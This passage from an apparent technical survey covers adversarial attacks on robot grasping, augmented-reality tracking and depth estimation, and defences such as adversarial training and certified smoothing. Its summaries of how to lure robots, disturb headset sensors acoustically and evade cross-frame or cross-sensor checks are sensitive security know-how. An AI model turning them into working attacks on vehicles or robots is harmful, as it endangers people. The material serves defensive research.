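In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked policies of this kind that use a wrist-mounted camera. They optimised the surface pattern of a mustard bottle so that a robot trained to reach for a soup can would reach for the bottle instead. Because the camera moves with the arm, the pattern had to work from many angles and distances. The optimisation started with distant views, where only coarse features are visible, and added finer detail for closer ones.

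The researchers compared the bottle with a flat patch optimised in the same way. The table gives simulated results by viewing angle, where 0° means the camera looks straight down. A run counted as failed if the robot didn't reach the soup can.

| Viewing angle | Reached patch | Reached bottle | Failed with patch | Failed with bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| 40–50° | 31% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
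| 70–90° | 11% | 34% | 44% | 57% |
| Average over all angles | 40% | 58% | 61% | 69% |

A flat patch looks like a thin strip from the side, while a bottle stays visible. This explains most of the difference in the first two columns of results.

The most informative comparison came from a separate test over different starting distances. The robot failed in 82% of runs with a pattern designed to draw it towards the bottle, but in 15% with a pattern designed only to disrupt its movements. Lee and colleagues explain that the robot recovers once a merely disruptive object leaves the camera's view. A successful lure stays in view because every wrong movement brings the camera closer to it. A test on separate images would miss this feedback. The disruptive pattern also serves as a rough control, because the robot almost never went to the bottle in those runs, which shows that it rarely reached for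 a bottle just because one was there.

The attack transferred well. Patterns optimised on one network caused failures in 70% to 78% of runs on three others, compared with 81% on the original. All four networks had learned the same task, which may have made transfer easier than it was for the depth attacks described earlier.

Lee and colleagues then made physical adversarial objects in two shapes and tested them on a Fetch robot in two settings. The robot failed to reach its goal in 82 of 120 trials and went to the adversarial object in 71. Moving the object during the task, or covering 40% to 70% of it, reduced the failure rate to between 50% and 60%. The results table has no matching trials with an ordinary object, so the attack may not have caused all 82 failures. The robot also only had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of an object, not pick it up. The policies were small networks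 trained for this one task, so the results don't show how a general-purpose robot model would behave.

### Objects that are physically hard to hold

A grasp can also fail when the robot perceives everything correctly. *AdvGrasp* changes an object's shape so that a particular grasp no longer holds it. A finger pressing with force N can provide an upward force of at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. For two fingers to lift a mass m, 2μN must be at least mg. With μ = 0.6 and a 1-kilogram object, each finger must press with at least 8.2 newtons. Shifting the centre of mass to one side adds a twisting force that the grip must also resist, and tilting the surface under a finger changes the directions in which it can push.

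The attack reduces both the weight the gripper can lift with a given force and the smallest disturbance that breaks its grip, while a smoothness penalty keeps the shape close to the original. In simulations with 20 everyday objects, the average force that a two-finger gripper needed to lift 1 kilogram rose from 19.8 to 26.1 newtons, and the average external force that the grip could withstand fell from 32.8 to 21.6 newtons. For a strawberry, the required lifting force rose from 8.3 newtons, almost the theoretical minimum, to 33.2, but six of the 20 objects became easier to lift.

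Wang and colleagues also printed two of the objects and weighted them to 1 kilogram. With the same gripping force, the robot lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions. A perfect depth map would not have prevented this, because the objects' physical shapes had changed. The problem was the choice of grasp, and PointNetGPD, a network that judges grasps from 3D points, failed to recognise many of the weakened grasps as bad. But the attack weakens one chosen grasp, so a robot that held the object elsewhere might still lift it.

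### Geometry in augmented reality

Augmented reality needs geometry to hide virtual objects behind real ones, fix them to surfaces and track the headset. A depth error affects each of these tasks differently.

Augmented reality software compares the depth of a virtual object with that of the real scene at each pixel, and draws the object only where it is nearer. A depth error matters here only if it changes which of the two is in front. Suppose a virtual cupboard stands 2.5 metres away and a real person stands 2 metres away. The picture is still correct if the headset places the person at 2.4 metres, but at 2.6 metres the cupboard covers them. On a headset that shows the room through cameras, the wearer then no longer sees the person. Overestimating the distance to the wall behind the cupboard, even by several metres, would not affect the picture.

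When an augmented reality headset anchors a virtual object at the wrong depth, the error stays hidden until the user moves. If a table is 2 metres away but the headset estimates 2.2 metres, a virtual cup placed on it looks right at first because the error lies along the line of sight. When the user steps half a metre to the side, the cup seems to slide across the table by 0.5 × 0.2/2.2 metres, or about 4.5 centimetres.

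An error in tracking the headset shifts all virtual objects at once. If the headset's estimated orientation is wrong by 1°, a virtual object 2 metres away shifts by 3.5 centimetres. Headsets usually track their position by combining camera images with motion sensor data, so a wrong depth map affects tracking only if the tracking software uses the map. In that case, the estimated position can drift, as in other SLAM systems.

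These effects are inferred from how the parts work, not measured in attacks on the depth estimates of a headset or phone. The closest experiments attacked other parts of augmented-reality systems.

### Attacks on pose, shared content and labels

In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used sound to disturb the motion sensors of a Microsoft HoloLens 2. These sensors contain tiny moving parts that vibrate strongly at certain frequencies, and the headset registers the vibration as movement. The attack changed the estimated pose without altering the camera images.

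The researchers first simulated the effect on ORB-SLAM3, an open-source program for visual and inertial tracking, using a 10-second recording of a walk. If nothing corrects it, a constant acceleration error a shifts the position by at²/2, so an error of 2.1 m/s² would shift it by 105 metres in 10 seconds. The final position was wrong by only about 1.1 metres. Corrections from the camera images and the program's own estimate of sensor bias must therefore have removed about 99% of the error.

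When the errors were larger, the result depended on how the software recovered. ORB-SLAM3 lost track and restarted from its origin, so the estimated position jumped back to the starting point. In OpenVINS, a tracking program that does not restart this way, the estimated position drifted without limit. In some runs this drift began well after the disturbance had ended.

The HoloLens 2 also snapped back in more than 90% of repeated trials. Virtual objects that should have stayed in place then moved with the headset. In one demonstration, a virtual wall remained in front of the viewer and blocked a noticeboard. In another, a virtual object that belonged outside a private office ended up on the desk inside. While the sound played, objects sometimes also shifted by a few tens of centimetres, which made a virtual keyboard hard to use.

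The attack has considerable limits. The speaker was 5 to 10 centimetres from the headset, the attack failed below about half the maximum volume, and the position snapped back only if the headset was moving. A Meta Quest 3 showed no obvious response in its sensor readings. Huang and colleagues suggest that its casing or sensor placement may protect it.

Slocum and colleagues (2024) found vulnerabilities in shared state, the record that lets several augmented reality users see the same virtual objects in the same places.

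Virtual content can mislead even when the geometry is correct. For *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 312 videos on a Quest 3. Half contain contradictory content, such as an arrow that points left beside text that says the restroom is on the right. They assume that the cameras and tracking work correctly, so the benchmark tests whether a model detects contradictions in meaning rather than in depth.

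Attackers can also use projectors to change the real scene. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, projected faint patterns onto objects so that image classifiers would mislabel them from many directions. They modelled each scene from 18 viewpoints and optimised one pattern for all of them. In tests on five scenes, with 20 new viewpoints each, the patterns caused a wrong label in 75% of cases and a wrong label chosen by the attacker in 32%. The best earlier methods reached 58% and 19%. In a separate test on three other scenes, optimising for 12 viewpoints instead of one raised the rate of wrong labels from 51% to 83%.

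The attack shows that projected light can keep its effect when the camera moves, although it targeted labels rather than depth. The projector experiments on depth models described earlier used a fixed view, so a similar method might extend them to a moving headset that estimates depth from single images. A headset with stereo cameras would be harder to mislead, because a pattern on a real surface appears at that surface's true disparity in both images. The drone attack avoided this constraint by shining light directly into the lenses.

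## Defences and guarantees for whole maps

Most of the attacks described so far targeted undefended models. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on perturbed images. This normally requires the correct output for each image, but many depth models learn without any measured depths.

### Training a depth model on attacked images

Self-supervised depth models learn from pairs of images, either stereo pairs or successive video frames. The network estimates the depth of each pixel in the first image. The training software uses these depths and the camera positions to calculate where each point should appear in the second image, then rebuilds the first image from the colours found there. A wrong depth usually gives the wrong colours, so the difference between the rebuilt image and the original can serve as the training loss.

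One way to get labels for adversarial training is to treat the undefended model's prediction on the clean image as correct, but the new model then learns the old one's mistakes. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, used the second view instead. Each training step works as follows:

1. Paste a flat picture of a car into a street scene at a chosen distance and angle, and paste it into the second view at the matching position.
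2. Perturb the car in the first view so that the model overestimates its depth.
3. Estimate the depth from the perturbed view.
4. Use this depth to rebuild the clean first view from the clean second view, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

With the KITTI cameras, a car 10 metres away shifts by 38.9 pixels between the views. If the perturbation raises the estimate to 16 metres, the software calculates a shift of 24.3 pixels and copies colours from about 15 pixels away from the correct place. The researchers chose the car's distance when they pasted it, so the second view in effect serves as the missing label.

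The table gives the average change in Monodepth2's predicted depth, in metres, when an attack perturbs the car. The perturbation could change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, so it is more like a printed patch than a small change to every pixel. Both defended models were trained on the same kind of perturbation, with cars 5 to 10 metres away at angles of up to 30° to either side.

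| Attack on the car | No defence | Trained with estimated labels | Trained with the second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pixels, any strength | 6.08 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 33% of pixels, any strength | 9.99 | 2.08 | 0.52 |
| Patch over a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 11.68 | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 17.10 | 6.14 | 3.46 |

The paper's summary compares the 0.25-metre error with 1.18 metres for training with estimated labels. But the 1.18 metres comes from a model trained on PGD perturbations, which differ from those in the test. Training on matching perturbations gave an error of 0.94 metres with estimated labels and 0.75 metres with true depths. The second view still gave the best result, but by a smaller margin.

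The defence reduced accuracy only slightly. On clean KITTI images, Monodepth2's mean absolute error rose from 2.13 to 2.16 metres, and that of DepthHints from 2.02 to 2.12. The robust segmentation models described earlier often lost far more accuracy. One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues perturbed only a pasted object, not the entire image. They also fine-tuned existing models for three passes through the data. Training Monodepth2 from scratch made it more robust but raised its clean error to 2.47 metres.

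The training used a picture of one black SUV, and robustness carried over only partly to other objects. Under the 10% attack, the error was 0.65 metres for a blue saloon, 1.57 metres for a grey SUV and 1.62 metres for a traffic barrier. Without the defence, the errors for these objects were between 4.3 and 6.4 metres, so the defence still helped, but the remaining error was up to 6.5 times as large as for the training car.

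The tests may also have missed stronger attacks. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, caused an error of 0.93 metres on the defended model at a budget of 0.1, while ordinary PGD caused 1.53 metres. A more refined attack should not do less damage, so APGD at least had not found the worst perturbation. The researchers also repeated their group's earlier road test with a patch on a real car. The hole in the depth map disappears in the published images, but the researchers give no error in metres.

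The flat picture approximates a patch on a car's rear reasonably well, but not a texture that covers the whole vehicle. The synthesis also left out glare, reflections and shadows. An extended version, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), accounts for lighting differences between the object and the scene, and presents the method as a general framework for any single-image depth model.

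### Averaging over shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* describes a defence that needs no retraining. It shifts the input image by a few pixels in every direction, runs the encoder on each copy, shifts the features back and averages them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels give 7 × 7 = 49 copies. The features of the real scene should largely agree across the copies, while the effect of the perturbation should vary more because the attacker computed it for one exact position of the pixels.

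Averaging shrinks unrelated effects much more than correlated ones, as it does with the gradients of several tasks. If the perturbation's effects on the 49 copies were unrelated, averaging would leave a seventh of the original effect. Under an attack that took the shifts into account, the correlation measured in a vision transformer for classification was between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. At a correlation of 0.37, averaging 49 copies leaves 62% of the effect, and more copies hardly reduce it further.

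The depth experiments used DINOv2 encoders of two sizes on 648 indoor images from the NYU-V2 dataset, with the PGD attack described earlier (a budget of 8/255 and 10 iterations). Lower scores are better.

| Encoder | Measure | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence | Share of damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | RMSE | 0.396 | 0.645 | 0.564 | 33% |
| ViT-B | Absolute relative error | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.155 | 19% |
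| ViT-B | Squared relative error | 0.061 | 0.383 | 0.163 | 68% |
| ViT-L | RMSE | 0.373 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 7% |
| ViT-L | Absolute relative error | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 6% |
| ViT-L | Squared relative error | 0.054 | 0.236 | 0.150 | 47% |

The paper's main depth result, a 68% recovery, is the best of these figures. It uses the squared relative error, which a few very large errors can dominate. The defence therefore seems to remove some of the largest errors but leaves most of the average error, especially with the larger encoder.

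The paper reports no depth attack that takes the defence into account. The shifts are fixed, so an attacker with access to the model could include all of them when computing the gradient. The researchers did test such an attack for classification, on an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under 100 iterations of PGD was 46.4% without the defence and 55.2% with it, but fell to 52.4% when the attacker accounted for the shifts. That attack removed about a third of the defence's benefit, and the loss for depth could be larger or smaller.

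An informed attack on one small image needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory. Many graphics cards have more than that, and an attacker doesn't have to work in real time as a car does. Both facts weaken the paper's argument that the memory requirement makes the attack impractical on standard hardware.

On stereo matching, the defence reduced PSMNet's average disparity error under PGD from 64 to 18 pixels at a budget of 0.005, but 71% of the pixels were still wrong. A simpler baseline, which adds random noise to the input, reduced the error to 11 pixels at the same budget. At a budget of 0.02, the defence's shifted copies worked much better than the noise but left 96% of the pixels wrong. In segmentation, the defence raised mIoU under SegPGD only from 0.4% to 2.3% at a budget of 8/255.

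### Checking one estimate against another

A system can also check the depth map against other information. The check must tolerate ordinary errors, so an attacker who knows the tolerance can try to stay within it. In the earlier braking example, a 10% overestimate led to an impact at 6.9 m/s.

A check between frames compares the change in estimated depth with the car's own movement. Suppose a car drives 1 metre towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres away, so the correct depth falls from 20 to 19 metres. If an attack doubles the depth in the second frame only, the estimate jumps from 20 to 38 metres, which is easy to detect. If it doubles the depth in both frames, the estimate falls from 40 to 38 metres. The obstacle then seems to come 2 metres closer instead of 1, but a depth network's ordinary error can hide a difference that small.

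Comparing frames that are farther apart makes the contradiction clearer. After the car drives 10 metres, the doubled estimate has fallen by 20 metres. But if the attack adds a constant 20 metres, the estimate falls by the correct amount, so comparing frames can't reveal the error at any distance. The system also needs to measure the car's movement independently, for instance with wheel sensors. If it calculates the movement from the same depth maps, doubling the depth also doubles the estimated movement, and the contradiction disappears. Other vehicles are harder to check because their movement is unknown.

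Comparing the outputs of different tasks, such as a depth map and an object detector's results, can expose an object that is missing or has an implausible size. But a single physical cause, such as the vehicle textures in *BiTAA* or a painted illusion, can distort both outputs.

Checking one sensor against another relies on their different physical principles. Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return, so a printed pattern that changes a camera's depth estimate should have little effect on the lidar's distance. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong, but not which. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can cause needless braking by fooling one of them. If it brakes only when both report one, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle.

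The protection also depends on whether the two sensors fail for the same reason. Suppose an attack fools the camera in 10% of cases and the lidar in 10%. If these failures are independent, both sensors fail in 1% of cases. If the lidar fails in 80% of the cases where the camera does, both fail in 8%. An object's shape can cause joint failures because it affects both the camera image and where the laser pulses reflect.

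Cheng and colleagues cite studies by Cao and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues, published between 2019 and 2021, that used spoofed signals or adversarial shapes to fool lidar sensors or the models that process their data. One, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), deals with systems that combine several sensors. The more recent attack by Cui and colleagues also targeted detectors that combine cameras with lidar. These detectors produce one set of detections from both sensors, so the experiments don't show whether separately comparing camera and lidar distances would have exposed the hidden traffic cone.

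### A guarantee for each pixel's class

A defence that resists known attacks may fail against a new one, as several robust segmentation models did. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a stated size limit can change the output. Randomized smoothing, the main method for large networks, runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for normally distributed noise, without assumptions about the network's design.

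Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class. A perturbation moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images. If the perturbation is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. For a perturbation of Euclidean length r, the class keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The class keeps its majority as long as r is below the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

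A certificate for a whole segmentation map would fail if a single pixel were unstable. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solved this by letting the model abstain at individual pixels. Its method, SegCertify, first guesses each pixel's class from 10 noisy copies of the image. It then runs the network on 100 new copies to test whether the network would predict that class on more than a fraction τ, such as 0.75, of all possible noisy copies. The model abstains at pixels where the test fails.

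A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if each pixel's test had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the image could have about 2,100 false certificates. The simplest correction divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels. With τ = 0.75, this raises the number of votes each test requires from 89 to 98 out of 100.

SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which tests the clearest pixels first and relaxes the requirement as pixels pass. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough for the rest. The probability that all certificates in the image are valid is then at least 99.9%.

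The table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images. The last two rows come from running the network on images reduced to a quarter of their width and height.

| Model | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels without a class | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 s |
| Trained with noise, not smoothed | none | 91% | 57% | 0% | 0.5 s |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 s |
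| SegCertify, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 82% | 43% | 13% | 71 s |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95, 500 copies | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 s |

Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training with noise rather than from abstaining. The model mainly abstains where several classes meet. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, the certified accuracy was at most 55%, compared with 77% for an ordinary model.

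These radii are very small for images of this size. If colours run from 0 to 1, changing every colour value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 79, nearly 100 times the largest radius in the table. Turning one black pixel white produces a perturbation of length 1.7, which is also outside the guarantee. The certificates therefore cover none of the printed patches, and few of the digital attacks at the usual budgets.

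Computing time is another obstacle. A smoothed model needs many runs for every prediction, even on images that nobody has attacked. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the long computing time the main weakness of randomized smoothing.

### One perturbation for all pixels

SegCertify certifies each pixel separately, although an attacker must use one perturbation for the whole image. Suppose the labels of 100 pixels depend on 100 separate parts of the image, and changing any one label takes a perturbation of length 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 1 can change any one of them, so separate certificates can't guarantee any label. But changing two labels at once takes a perturbation of length √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13, which is over the budget. The attacker can therefore change at most one label, and at least 99 of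 the 100 are safe.

A collective certificate gives a minimum number of labels that will stay the same under any single perturbation. Schuchardt and colleagues published the earliest version in 2021. It ignores changes outside each pixel's receptive field, so it helps only if the receptive fields are small. Many segmentation networks, however, use context from the entire image.

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extended the idea to networks that use the whole image but rely mostly on nearby pixels. They divide the image into a grid and use different noise for each cell's labels, with little noise nearby and more noise far away. The prediction stays accurate because the important part of the image remains clear. The certificate for label n then has the form

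Σ_d w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ · (x′_d − x_d)² < η⁽ⁿ⁾

The sum runs over all the colour values, x′ is the perturbed image, and η⁽ⁿ⁾ measures how stable the label is. For normally distributed noise, the weight w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ is 1/σ_d², so changes in noisier areas count less. If σ_d is 0.2 nearby and 1 far away, a nearby change counts 25 times as much as a distant one.

If two labels, one in the left half of the image and one in the right, each have a 90% majority, η is 1.64. An attacker then needs a perturbation of length 0.26 to change either label, but 0.36 to change both. For attack budgets between these values, the collective certificate guarantees one of the two labels, while separate certificates guarantee neither. This advantage disappears when the noise is equal everywhere, because a perturbation longer than both certified radii then invalidates both certificates, wherever it lies in the image.

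For a full image, software searches for the division of the budget that breaks the most certificates by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Solving it for every pixel would take too much computation, so Schuchardt and colleagues group pixels and round their certificates. On image segmentation, they report higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than earlier methods. But each grid cell needs its own noisy copies, so using 100 copies per cell on a 2 by 3 grid requires 600 runs of the network.

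### Limits on a predicted distance

Depth is continuous, so there are no classes to vote on. Averaging the noisy predictions gives a weak guarantee because a few extreme values can move the mean a long way. Suppose depths lie between 0 and 80 metres, the mean prediction at a pixel is 20 metres, and the perturbation is half as long as the noise scale σ. The standard bound guarantees only that the attacked mean lies between 9.6 and 34.5 metres, even if all the noisy predictions are close to 20 metres.

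Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the mean with the median. The question of whether a prediction is below some distance has two possible answers, so the limit on how far a vote can change applies to it. If a perturbation has length ε, the attacked median lies between two percentiles of the clean noisy predictions:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

When ε is half of σ, these are Φ(−0.5) and Φ(0.5), the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the predictions at a pixel are normally distributed with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the attacked median lies between 19.5 and 20.5 metres. When ε equals σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles, or 19 and 21 metres. The software estimates these percentiles from samples, so it widens the interval slightly to allow for sampling error.

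Chiang and colleagues used median smoothing to limit how far an attacker could move an object detector's boxes. They also denoised each copy before running the detector, which brings the predictions closer together and narrows the interval. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) builds on median smoothing for networks that score image quality.

A developer could apply the same method to every pixel of a depth map. A planner could then use the near end of each interval to brake in time for the worst case. But the intervals would probably be wide at object outlines. If 60% of the noisy copies place an edge pixel on a car at 20 metres and 40% place it on the background at 60 metres, the median is 20 metres, but the 69th percentile is 60. An attack could then make the car's edge disappear without violating the guarantee. The method would also need a correction for the number of pixels, as in segmentation.

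Non-exhaustive searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no depth estimator with a certificate of this kind. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, describe certified regression as under-explored. They obtained tighter guarantees by also using the gradient of the smoothed prediction, but tested this on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, which requires one number per image, whereas a depth map requires hundreds of thousands. Recent work on depth has concentrated on measuring robustness. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, test how depth models respond to controlled changes in objects, cameras, materials and lighting, which can reveal failures but not rule them out.

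### Certificates against patches

A patch can change colours by any amount, so a certificate against patches has to assume a limit on the area they cover. For example, suppose an image is 100 columns wide and a model makes 100 predictions, each from a different band of 4 neighbouring columns, with bands wrapping around at the edge. Each prediction counts as one vote for a class. A patch 5 columns wide overlaps at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so it can change at most 8 votes. A class that leads by more than 16 votes therefore stays ahead whatever the patch looks like.

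Fischer and colleagues cite two patch certificates for classifiers, by Levine and Feizi (2020) and by Lin and colleagues (2021). For segmentation, Schuchardt and colleagues describe a method by Yatsura and colleagues (2022) that proves robustness to patches but certifies each pixel independently. The method therefore doesn't use the fact that a single patch must cause all the errors.

The scheme with bands could also limit how far a patch can shift a depth estimate. If a patch can change at most 8 of 100 predictions for a pixel, the attacked median must lie between the 42nd and 59th of the sorted clean predictions. But a narrow band leaves out most of the road, the horizon and the surrounding objects, which depth networks use to judge distance, so the clean predictions would probably be poor. Wider bands would show more of the scene, but a patch would then affect more predictions. If the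 bands were 50 columns wide, the same patch could overlap 54 of them, which is more than half, so the median would have no guarantee.
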